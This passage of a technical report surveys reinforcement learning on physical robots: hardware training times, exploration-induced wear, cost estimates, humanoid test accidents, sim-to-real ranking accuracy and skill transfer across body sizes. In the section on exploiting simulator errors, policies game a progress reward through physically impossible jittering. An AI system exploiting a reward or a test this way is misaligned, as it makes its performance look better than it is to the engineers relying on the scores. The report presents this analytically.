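Two of the three algorithms, NN-MPPI and MaxDiff, learned to balance the puck at the centre in less than 15 minutes. Both train a world model of the platform and puck, then use it to compare thousands of possible action sequences. MaxDiff also rewards the robot for varied experience. The third algorithm, SAC, has no world model. It trained for five times as long and still failed completely in some runs.

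Learning to balance the puck at any requested point took about two and three-quarter hours. The team began with targets near the centre and spread them over the whole platform during the first half of training. Without this schedule, the puck often got stuck in a corner. The paper reports average distances from the target instead of success rates.

| Algorithm | Average error at the centre | Average error at any point |
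|---|---|---|
| NN-MPPI | 1.98 cm | 5.26 cm |
| MaxDiff | 3.72 cm | 4.37 cm |
| SAC | 6.38 cm | 6.51 cm |

The puck is 5 cm wide, so even the best result on the harder task was off by most of a puck's width. MaxDiff's extra exploration helped on that task but made the platform less steady on the easy one.

For the damage tests, the team let MaxDiff learn the centre task for half an episode. They then twisted three of the six tubes until they buckled, or cut through the main strands of three tubes with bolt cutters, and let training continue. In five runs with each kind of damage, the robot ended up balancing about as well as it did with all its tubes intact. People found the damaged platform harder to steer by hand, so the damage did change how it moved.

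The robot was stronger than the task required, which made the damage easier to cope with. The task involved tilting in only two directions, and a cut tube still partly works, whereas a single leak can make an air-driven muscle fail completely. The experiment also didn't test falls, because the platform stays in one place. But it is good evidence that damage needn't end a training run or require starting again. The tubes also ran for more than 80 hours without breaking by accident, whereas Avtges and colleagues note that breakages complicated the 20-hour training of an earlier soft arm.

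### Larger robots and arms

Researchers have trained walking robots on hardware for more than two decades. Lupu and colleagues list an early example from 2004, when Kohl and Stone used reinforcement learning to tune the gait of Sony's Aibo robot dog. In 2022 Smith, Kostrikov and Levine taught a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, to walk in 20 minutes. DayDreamer, a system by Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, took about an hour to teach the same type of robot to walk. It trained a world model on the robot's own experience and trained the policy inside that model.

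Extra weight mainly makes each fall more damaging. It doesn't necessarily slow learning, since the A1 weighs about ten times as much as the Open Ant and learned at least as fast.

Demonstrations can shorten the early stage, when most actions fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a robot learned to score goals on a 7 by 4.8 metre half-pitch. It started with 50 expert demonstrations and could take at most 7,000 actions of its own. The most successful of four methods was scoring within 10 minutes of training, and the next best within 20. Both had a form of memory, and a version without it didn't score during training. Neither did a policy that only copied the demonstrations, so the demonstrations weren't enough by themselves.

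In tests after training, the best policy scored five goals within 10 minutes and the next best took 16 minutes. The researchers used simulation to repeat the experiment with different random starting points. The times on the real robot probably come from few runs, and luck may account for some of the difference.

Arms don't fall over, and they can often return to a starting position by themselves, so they can practise for hours with little help, as Büchler and colleagues' muscular arm did. Humanoids are harder to train this way. Hu and colleagues' humanoid was small and had trained in simulation before it practised walking. None of these experiments involved a full-size humanoid learning to walk from random movements, where falls would be most frequent and most expensive.

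### How exploration causes wear

How a robot explores also affects what breaks. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, compared several exploration methods for Leo, a two-legged walking robot at Delft University of Technology. They measured total reward and two kinds of damage: falls and gearbox fatigue.

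Gearboxes wear because of backlash, the small gap between the teeth of neighbouring gears. When a motor changes direction, its gear crosses the gap and strikes the next one. Each strike does little harm, but a learner that keeps reversing the motor causes many.

A popular method called ε-greedy takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. A random action usually lasts for only one step, so a motor may reverse and then immediately reverse again. Time-correlated noise changes gradually instead. A simple version is

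*n*ₜ₊₁ = φ*n*ₜ + √(1 − φ²) *z*ₜ.

Here *n*ₜ is the noise added to the robot's command at step *t*, *z*ₜ is a new random number from a bell curve with an average of zero, and φ sets how strongly each noise value depends on the one before. When φ is 0, the noise values are independent. If the noise alone decided which way the motor turned, the chance of a reversal at each step would be arccos(φ)/π. At 50 steps a second, the motor would reverse an average of 25 times a second when φ is 0 and about 7 times when φ is 0.9.

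But gradual noise can make the robot fall more often, because it keeps pushing in the same direction. Over many steps, the total push is typically larger by a factor of √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which is about 4.4 when φ is 0.9. A longer push takes the robot into less familiar positions, where it may discover a better gait or lose its balance.

The results for Leo fit this reasoning. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a standard kind of time-correlated noise, led to the highest reward but also the most falls. Another method, PADA, which makes each action depend on the previous one, drastically reduced gearbox fatigue, but the robot still fell often. The researchers therefore designed four new methods that borrowed from both, and one with time-correlated noise did better than ε-greedy on all three benchmarks, apparently reward, falls and fatigue. In his doctoral thesis, *Safer reinforcement learning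 for robotics*, Koryakovskiy concluded that time-correlated exploration is safer than ε-greedy on a physical robot. But since the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process caused the most falls, correlation alone doesn't make exploration safe, and the kind of correlation has to suit the robot.

Newer systems also smooth their exploration. SARSA(λ) on the Open Ant used ε-greedy and chose actions at random about a quarter of the time, but each action was a smooth movement lasting half a second. Avtges and colleagues averaged every new command with the previous one. When using SAC, Lupu and colleagues also limited the Open Ant's knees to a range of 20 degrees and its hips to 45, to restrict how far random commands could move them.

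### A cost example

Whether fewer falls are worth more gear wear depends on what it costs to repair fall damage and worn gears. Suppose a small robot and a large one each fall 600 times while learning to walk. If the small one needs a US$50 repair every 200 falls and the large one needs a US$5,000 repair every 50, the repairs cost US$150 for the small robot and US$60,000 for the large one.

Repairs are only part of the cost. Suppose also that each robot practises for 20 hours and lasts 1,000 hours before it needs replacing, and that staff cost US$50 an hour. One person watches the small robot and takes 12 seconds to pick it up after a fall. Two people watch the large one and need five minutes to lift it with a crane. The small robot costs US$2,200, like the Open Ant. The large one costs US$90,000, the approximate price of a Unitree H1 humanoid according to Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid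 robot had a meltdown during lab testing session*. Apart from these two prices, all the figures are assumptions.

| Assumed cost | Small robot | Large robot |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | $150 | $60,000 |
| Use of the robot for 20 hours | $44 | $1,800 |
| Supervision during practice | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Picking the robot up | $100 | $5,000 |
| Total | $1,294 | $68,800 |

The large robot costs about 53 times as much to train as the small one, and its repairs alone cost two-thirds of the price of a new large robot. Training the large robot takes 70 hours, including the time to pick it up, compared with 22 hours for the small one.

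These assumptions may understate the small robot's repair costs. ToddlerBot survived at most seven falls before something broke. At one US$50 repair every seven falls, the small robot's repairs would cost about US$4,300 instead of US$150. Its total cost would still be less than a tenth of the large robot's.

Staff time makes up 85 percent of the small robot's total cost, so a task that lets it practise unattended would save the most. For the large robot, repairs make up 87 percent. If practice in simulation or a recovery policy cut its falls from 600 to 30, the total would drop to about US$7,000, so even expensive measures to prevent falls could be worthwhile.

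The average also doesn't show how much damage one bad landing can do. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg when a side flip went wrong at a public demonstration in October 2026. A robot just starting to learn could suffer the same damage on its first attempt.

### Accidents during tests and training

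The cost example leaves out injuries. Several accidents and near misses involving humanoid robots in tests or training became public in 2025 and 2026, mostly through videos that spread online. These cases can't show how often such accidents happen, because a laboratory may never publish the ones nobody filmed.

In May 2025, a Unitree H1 hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory began to thrash. heise's *Malfunction* reports that engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. The video shows the near miss, but the cause is unconfirmed. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* cites unnamed experts who said the robot's balance software treated the pull of its tether as a fall.

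Another H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane that July, damaging equipment and bringing the crane down. Video confirms the accident. According to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, Cix Liv, who was responsible for the robot, said that his team had run a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), from the AI incident news monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adds that the robot narrowly missed technicians. This detail comes from an AI-generated summary and is best treated as alleged.

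Two later cases involved kicks. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) collects reports from December 2025 that a G1 kicked an engineer. The reports treat the contact as established but don't make clear whether the engineer was hurt. In September 2026, a video showed a humanoid kicking a remote control out of its operator's hands. This near miss is also established. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* says nobody was injured and nobody has announced a cause. It calls the event a public demonstration, while iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026) calls it a test.

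In August 2026, a humanoid robot practising for a sprint in Beijing failed to slow down and ran into a wall, which the organisers had padded because other robots had overrun the track. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot Snaps In Half After Full-Speed Crash At 'Robot Olympics' Training* (2026) reports that the robot nearly broke in two. The video shows the damage, and the report mentions no injuries.

The most serious claims are allegations in a lawsuit. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company for dismissing him after he raised safety concerns. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), he alleges that impact tests on one of the company's humanoids produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*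 reports that the gash was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News reports three-quarters. Figure says the allegations are false and that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

None of these reports establishes that a robot injured someone during training, and none describes an untrained robot exploring at random. In the July 2025 accident, the robot was running a policy meant for a robot standing on the floor. If the alleged cause of the May accident is correct, both robots went out of control partly because they were hanging from equipment meant to protect them. Training in simulation doesn't remove this danger, because engineers often hang a humanoid the same way when they first run a new policy on it.

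## How well simulated skill works on the real robot

Researchers could avoid almost all the damage and delay of real practice if policies trained in simulation always worked as well on hardware. No simulator reproduces the world completely, and how closely it must match the world to make real practice unnecessary depends on the task. A walking robot can usually cope with slight errors in the simulated floor, but a robot fitting a peg into a tight hole needs the simulated hole to be almost exactly right.

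### What simulators get wrong

Simulators simplify physics so that they can run quickly. The table lists common simplifications.

| Part of the physics | What a simple simulator does |
|---|---|
| Contact | Lets objects sink into each other slightly, or forces them apart too fast |
| Friction | Uses one fixed value for a surface that changes |
| Motor delay | Moves a joint as soon as the command arrives |
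| Heat | Keeps motors at full strength however long they run |
| Wear | Keeps gears and feet as good as new |
| Soft materials | Replaces cloth or cables with rigid pieces |
| Liquids | Leaves them out, or divides them into a limited number of particles |

Engineers can add many of these effects if they can measure them. For the Open Ant's simulation, Lupu and colleagues measured friction by standing the robot on a tilted piece of the floor material, and joint stiffness by pressing a leg down on a kitchen scale. They left out a delay they had noticed in the cheaper motors. They also used a single friction value, which couldn't account for the dust that built up underfoot.

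Errors in simulating contact can turn a successful attempt into a failure. In one test in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine, the program that works out how objects move, wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall. It removed the supposed overlap in a single step of 4 milliseconds, and the can flew out at 22 metres per second. Across 99 such errors, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm, which takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second to remove in one step.

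Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a fixed threshold that made PhysX, a widely used physics engine, mishandle very small pieces of the wall. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts instead of 89.

### How a learner exploits an error

The flying can made a good policy look bad, but reinforcement learning tends to produce policies that look better in simulation than they are. Training reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including behavior that works only because of a fault in the simulated physics.

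In early experiments with the simulated Open Ant, some policies switched the joints rapidly back and forth, which made the feet jitter and the robot slide forward. This earned a high reward because the reward measured only progress, but the real robot couldn't move this way. Lupu and colleagues checked for the fault by sending rapid commands to the simulated motors, and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts so that the robot no longer slid.

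Smaller errors can also affect which policy looks best. Suppose researchers train 2,304 policies that would all walk equally fast on the real robot, and the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per second. The best-looking policy will typically score about 3.5 centimetres per second above the average, entirely because of its error. Comparing more policies in simulation therefore makes the top score less trustworthy.

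### The Open Ant's transfer test

Lupu and colleagues trained that many policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. They used no domain randomization. They then picked ten with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres per second, the highest they had seen, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes without further learning. (The paper speaks of ten policies but numbers them from 1 to 11.)

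All of the policies walked in the right direction on the robot, so the simulation had captured enough of the physics for basic walking. But the best policy in simulation came sixth on the robot. The simulated speeds were evenly spread, so at least one of the five policies that beat it must have been about 5 centimetres per second slower than it in simulation.

Chance may explain part of the change, since each policy apparently had only one run. The robot also got tangled in its cable during some runs, but this was more common with policies that had low simulated scores, so it doesn't easily explain why the best policy fell behind.

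When researchers choose a policy, a changed ranking matters more than a lower score. If a simulator exaggerated every speed by 50%, the fastest simulated policy would still be the fastest on the robot. But suppose one policy walks at 20 centimetres per second in simulation and 10 on the robot, while another walks at 16 and 14. Researchers who rely on the simulator will pick the policy that is slower on the robot, and they won't find out unless they test both on hardware. Training has the same problem because, as Lupu and colleagues noted, improving a policy requires comparing it with another, and a learner in a faulty simulator may keep the worse one.

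### Simulated and real scores for handling objects

Several groups have tested whether simulators rank policies correctly at handling objects. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of policies and *d* is the difference between a policy's ranks in simulation and on the robot. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. With five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ to 0.9.

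*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies that act on camera images and written instructions. The researchers ran them on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 attempts in three simulators and 1,115 on a real arm. They varied the images, layout, instruction wording and objects. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. A little extra training in REALM before the test raised that simulator's correlation to 0.875.

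These averages combine very different results. When the wording changed, VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly, but when the images changed, the correlation was zero. Some of this difference may be luck, since each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change.

A simulator built to match one particular setup can do better. For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a detailed simulation of a tabletop with a cheap 3D-printed arm. He tested five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm. None had trained on real data from his setup, and one combined a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with a learned policy that did the grasping.

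| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The rankings are identical, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Still, the bottom two policies were one success apart on the real arm, so one more failure by the better of them would have tied them. Simulation also overstated every policy's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. Hickok knew of two likely reasons. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock over or push, and he had shrunk many of the larger objects in simulation.

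Simulation can also understate success. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a policy that stacked dishes in every real attempt but in only 34 percent of simulated ones. The simulator still ranked three policies on this task without a serious mistake. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulated success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points, but simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine cases. In the ninth case, the policies' success rates on the real robot were nearly tied, at 40 and 35 percent.

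Simulated and real scores agree less when a task needs precision. *X2Real* (2026) measured their linear correlation, or how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. The correlation was 0.96 for general handling tasks but fell to 0.74 when the researchers included three precision tasks. On the easier tasks, a policy trained on real data could make up for differences in the simulator by trying again, but mistakes on the precision tasks were harder to recover from.

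*MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three policies in two scenes and two conditions, with 30 attempts per combination in simulation and 30 on a real arm. The linear correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without breaking a safety rule. The researchers concluded that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe each policy is on the real robot. Absolute scores matter when a laboratory has to decide whether a robot is safe enough to use.

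A good result in one laboratory may not hold in another. SIMPLER could rank real policies in its designers' earlier tests, yet it did worst in the three-simulator comparison. Fixing one fault can make a large difference. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the false contacts in PhysX, the simulated ranking of five policies followed their ranking on a real robot.

### Correcting a simulator with real data

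*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* warns that adding detail is rarely enough, because some properties stay uncertain and some effects stay out of the model. Engineers can instead record the real robot and adjust the simulator's settings until it reproduces the recordings. They can also train a network to predict the remaining error:

*f*real(*s*, *a*) ≈ *f*sim(*s*, *a*) + *g*(*s*, *a*).

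Here *f*sim is the simulator's prediction of what happens after action *a* in state *s*, *f*real is what happens on the robot, and *g* is the learned correction.

Better motor models can help a lot. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes a motor model that researchers fitted to recorded movements without a torque sensor. The model cut the average error in joint position from 14.2 milliradians to about 8. A small robot whose policy had trained with the new model walked 1.64 metres instead of 1.12 in the same test, and veered 27 degrees off course instead of 109.

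Other groups correct the simulated robot's commands so that its movements match the recordings. *ASAP* (2025) reports that this reduced errors in copying movements by up to 52.7 percent, and its policies performed jumps and kicks on a Unitree G1. *QuadVerse* (2026) uses only about ten minutes of recorded real walking to correct for effects such as delay and friction in the motors.

Peg insertion requires more precision. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that transfer failed without accurate models of the arm's motors and movement. The team had to run the same control software in simulation and on the arm, then fit the motor settings until the typical joint error was below 2 degrees. With that accuracy, the real arm could insert pegs.

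Predicting a robot's movements more accurately doesn't always improve its control. In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), better measurements of a Booster K1 humanoid improved predictions but did little for control. The researchers suggest that the robot's own sensors may not reveal all the properties that matter. Like a world model, a learned correction may be wrong for movements that the recordings don't cover, such as a hard fall.

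### Video simulators and failed attempts

Some world models that generate video predict real success rates well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested one called HF-WM on six policies, with 90 matched sessions for each. GPT-5, a language model that can also process images, classified each attempt in the generated videos as a success or a failure. The resulting success rates had a linear correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

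HF-WM's task was easier than that of many simulators because it received the policy's whole sequence of actions in advance. When a policy has to respond to generated images, one wrong image can lead to a wrong action, and the errors build up. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) still reports strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly optimistic scores. Its starting positions were within the range that its training data covered.

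Success rates don't show whether a model reproduces failures accurately. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven video models on 20 two-armed tasks, using the conventional simulator RoboTwin as the reference. They ran five policies 50 times on each task and compared the failures. They also repeated the RoboTwin runs to see how much agreement to expect when runs differ only by chance.

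| Measure | Seven video models | RoboTwin repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation for the stage at which policies fail | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |

Even the model that best predicted success was almost no help in showing where different policies failed. An engineer using it might spend weeks improving a robot's grasp when the robot was failing at putting objects down.

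Zhang and colleagues also changed the position, angle or size of objects just enough to cause a sharp drop in success. The models underestimated the drop in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100 percent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Such errors are dangerous because they make a policy look reliable in conditions where it fails.

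RoboTwin is an imperfect reference because some of its failures may come from false contacts, like the one that sent the can flying out of the basket. But Zhou and colleagues found false contacts mainly in tasks with thin-walled containers, so these errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Many errors begin when the robot touches something. In *RoboWorld*'s generated videos, objects sometimes fell apart or changed shape after contact, and the automatic judge sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an existing video model often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Extra training reduced the model's average error in success rates, again compared with RoboTwin, from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

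*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports another partial fix. With false alarms held at 10 percent, the model detected 70 percent of failures three-quarters of the way through an attempt, up from 53 percent. But it had trained on the same attempts, and using its predictions to choose actions did not clearly improve results on a real task.

Policies trained inside a video model may also learn to exploit its errors, much as the simulated Open Ant earned reward by jittering its feet. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing whether a policy can earn reward through impossible contacts or other visual faults.

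### The price of fidelity

More accurate physics takes more computing time, especially for soft materials. A rigid block needs only a position, an orientation and their rates of change, while a detailed model of a soft block divides it into many small elements that can each stretch and bend. If *h* is the width of an element, the number of elements in a block grows as 1/*h*³. With the simplest methods, smaller elements also need proportionally shorter time steps, so

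computing cost ∝ 1/*h*³ × 1/*h* = 1/*h*⁴.

Halving the width of the elements then makes the simulation take about 16 times as much computation. Other methods allow longer time steps but need more computation for each one.

The difference in speed between rigid and soft simulations is large even in software designed for soft materials. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, ran 2.03 million steps a second on one graphics card for a task of balancing a rigid pole on a cart, but only 8,860 for a task where a robot pushed a soft object. At those speeds, 50 million steps would take 25 seconds for the pole and 94 minutes for the soft object. The pole task is also simpler in other ways, so softness doesn't account for the whole difference.

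Engineers can train a policy on a model that takes little compute and test it on a more detailed one. *WireCraft* (2026) offers two models of an industrial wire. One is a chain of rigid links and ran in 8,192 copies at once. The other bends like a real wire but failed at 4,096 copies. *WireCraft* uses the chain for most training and the bending wire for tests where contact matters. This saves time, but a policy can still learn behavior from the chain that doesn't work on a real wire.

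Soft materials can be simulated to some extent. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success when robots handled soft objects. For long, thin robot arms, *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (2025) recommends modelling the arm as a flexible rod, which takes much less computation than dividing its whole volume into elements.

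A team can also replace the physics simulator with a small model learned from recordings. Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* for a 30 cm silicone arm that bends when air fills its chambers. No existing simulator reproduced the arm faithfully. They recorded the arm for 2.2 hours as it responded to 400 random pressure settings, then used five minutes of computing to fit a model with six variables. A policy trained in this model for three hours could follow moving targets on the real arm without further practice. They estimated the same training on hardware would have taken three years.

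This makes soft arms much easier to train, but the recordings showed the arm moving freely, so the model doesn't cover collisions. Protection in collisions is a main reason for making a robot soft. Soft bodies and simulation can therefore conflict as ways of reducing harm, because a soft body makes real mistakes less harmful but harder to simulate.

### Where transfer is routine

Moving a policy from simulation to a real robot is now routine for walking on ordinary ground. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says rigid-body physics is enough for most legged robots and for picking up and placing rigid objects. Experiments with ANYmal, the Open Ant and recent humanoids support this for walking. Policies for placing rigid objects also transfer, but less reliably, as the large drops in Hickok's success rates show.

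Tight insertion still needs careful measurement for each robot, partly because soft contact models let objects overlap slightly, so a simulated part can slide into a hole where the real part would jam. Cloth, cables, food and body tissue need models that can change shape, and collisions with soft robots remain hard to simulate. Performance on long jobs is also uncertain because motors heat up and parts wear out.

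Researchers could test a simulator directly by giving a policy trained in it more practice on the real robot and measuring how much the policy improves. If it hardly improves, the simulator has captured enough physics for that task. Otherwise, researchers can record how many hours of practice and how many repairs were needed to make up for the missing physics. They could repeat the test after several weeks of use to see whether heat and wear have changed the result.

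Such tests need more real attempts than most groups make. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 50 to 60 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers need about 390 attempts with each version of the policy. With 45 attempts each, as in Hickok's comparison, they can reliably detect only differences of nearly 30 points or more. Rare accidents are even harder to rule out. After 300 attempts without one, researchers can conclude only that the accident rate is probably below 1 percent.

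## Whether skill carries over from a weak body to a strong one

Starting with a weak robot, as Gopnik proposed, pays off only if a strong robot can use some of what the weak one learned.

### What could carry over

Robots learn several kinds of things during practice, and some depend on the body much more than others.

| What the robot learned | How much it depends on the body |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Little, though a taller robot sees them from another angle |
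| The order of steps in a task | Little, unless one of the bodies can't do a step |
| How objects behave | Partly, because a small robot often practises with smaller and lighter objects |
| How to move | Heavily, because limb length, weight, motors and stiffness all matter |

Perception is the easiest part of a skill to share between robot bodies. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to control a wide variety of robot arms. They took the parts that process camera images and written instructions from existing general-purpose models and left them unchanged for every arm.

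Some movement skills also carry over easily when weight and balance hardly matter. *Dimension-variable Mapless Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy that steers a circular robot around obstacles and can be reused on circular robots of other sizes. If the new robot is twice as wide, the software halves all the distances it measures, runs the old policy, and doubles the forward speed the policy outputs. A robot that can't reach that speed follows the same curve more slowly. Walking and lifting are harder to convert because they depend on forces as well as distances.

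### Why movement doesn't simply scale

A short robot falls over faster than a tall one, as a pencil balanced on its end falls faster than a broom. For bodies of the same shape, the time a fall takes is proportional to √(*h*/*g*), where *h* is now the body's height, so a robot half as tall falls in about 71 percent of the time. By the same rule, ToddlerBot topples in about 65 percent of the time a Unitree G1 takes, so a step timed to stop ToddlerBot from falling would come too early on the G1.

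Other quantities grow at different rates, as the table shows for a robot that doubles in height but keeps the same shape and materials. *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (2026) gives the rules for mass, step rate and walking speed, and the table's other entries follow from the same physics.

| Quantity | Change when height doubles |
|---|---|
| Time to fall over | 1.4 times |
| Steps per second | 0.71 times |
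| Walking speed | 1.4 times |
| Mass | 8 times |
| Torque needed against gravity | 16 times |
| Torque from motors of twice the size | Roughly 8 times |

ToddlerBot's designers used the rule that the torque a robot needs grows with its height times its weight. Since weight grows with the cube of height, the torque needed grows with the fourth power. A motor's torque grows only with roughly the cube of its size, so a robot scaled to twice the size has about half the torque it needs to move in the same way. Designers can add gearing or use relatively bigger motors, but this changes the robot's speed or weight.

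Real robots depart from these rules in other ways too, because parts don't come in every size. *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* compares two walking robots, Mugatu and the smaller Zippy. Zippy had no room for the sensor that Mugatu's control method requires, but it was still faster for its size.

Size also affects how a robot explores, as *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes for Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. A joint's gain sets how much torque its controller applies for a given position error, and a heavy robot needs a higher gain to keep its joints from sagging. But with a high gain, even small random changes to the target positions require more torque than the motors can supply. Many different exploratory commands then produce the same maximum torque, so the robot learns little from them. Lower gains make learning easier, but the policy then works less well on the real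 robot.

### Converting a policy to another size

Software can correct for some physical differences between bodies if those differences are known. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) transferred a policy to a different system by converting its inputs and outputs, without retraining it. They used Buckingham's Pi theorem, by which physical quantities can be combined into numbers without units, such as a torque divided by the torque due to gravity. Two systems of different sizes behave the same way if all these numbers match.

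Take a policy π that learned to swing up and balance a pendulum of mass *m*₀ and length *l*₀. For a pendulum of mass *m* and length *l* under the same gravity, the converted policy applies the torque

τ = (*ml* / *m*₀*l*₀) × π(θ, ω√(*l*/*l*₀)),

where θ is the pendulum's angle and ω is its speed of rotation. If the new pendulum is twice as long and eight times as heavy, the software multiplies the measured speed by 1.4, runs the old policy and multiplies the resulting torque by 16. Ideally the policy should also act less often. One that made 50 decisions a second on the small pendulum should make about 35 on the large one.

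Pascoa and colleagues tested this on a real pendulum, a carbon tube with movable weights, using a policy trained in simulation. In three of the set-ups, the motor could supply about 41 percent of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. These set-ups were physically similar despite their different sizes, and converting the policy between them lost no performance. When the motor's limit didn't match, the converted policy was no longer guaranteed to be the best, but it worked over a wider range than the unconverted one. Simulated tests on HalfCheetah, the planar runner, showed the same pattern for masses and leg lengths from half to double the original.

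The longest real pendulum was only 1.4 times as long as the shortest, and a pendulum never touches the ground. A walking robot has many more quantities to match, including the stiffness, damping and motor inertia of every joint. As the table shows, even a perfect enlargement would not match the original in motor strength. For controllers that plan ahead with a model, *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (2025) also requires a small laboratory system and its full-size counterpart to be dynamically similar for results to carry over.

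A policy trained on one robot can help another learn faster even when their bodies don't match exactly. In *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a walking policy trained on a simplified body scored lower on the full robot than on the simplified body, but much higher than an untrained policy. The full robot also made progress over bumps that had stopped the simplified one, possibly because the simplified body couldn't produce enough force. A weak robot may therefore fail because it lacks strength rather than skill. *Hardware Conditioned Policies for Multi-Robot Transfer Learning* (2018) similarly reports that a policy trained on other kinds of arm learned to use a new kind much faster than one trained from scratch.

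### From a soft arm to a stiff one

A difference in stiffness causes a different problem, even between arms of the same size, because the same position error produces more force in a stiffer arm. Suppose a policy aims 1 cm too low when it puts a cup on a table. A soft arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses with 2 newtons, and the cup lands safely. A stiff arm at 20,000 newtons per metre would press with 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg object, and could break the cup. Training on the soft arm would not have corrected the error, because it did no harm there.

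Learning in a soft body can also be harder. *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024) describes a test with soft manipulators of one design in two materials, a flexible plastic called TPU and a much softer silicone. The researchers trained policies to turn a knob with each version, then tried each policy on the other version.

| Trained on | Run on | Rank |
|---|---|---|
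| TPU | TPU | 1 |
| TPU | Silicone | 2 |
| Silicone | TPU | 3 |
| Silicone | Silicone | 4 |

The policy trained on silicone worked better on the stiffer plastic, TPU, than on silicone, so moving to a stiffer body did not harm the skill. Policies trained on TPU did better still on both bodies. The researchers attribute this to silicone's less predictable response to each command, which slows learning. These results suggest that skill can carry over to a stiffer body, but that very soft bodies are harder to learn on. However, both bodies are soft, and excess force is less likely to cause damage when turning a knob than when handling a fragile object.

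A strong robot can also keep some of the softness it learned with. *SoftMimic* (2025) presents a humanoid policy whose stiffness an operator can set over a wide range. In collisions, it applied nearly half the force of a standard stiff policy. Engineers could start such a robot at its softest setting and stiffen it as its aim improved. The robot would never have to switch bodies, but it would have its full weight from the first day.

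### Bodies that change during learning

Some researchers have tried letting robots grow gradually from a small body to a large one, as animals do. There is little research on this. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) counts only four earlier cases in which a simulated robot's body changed while it was behaving.

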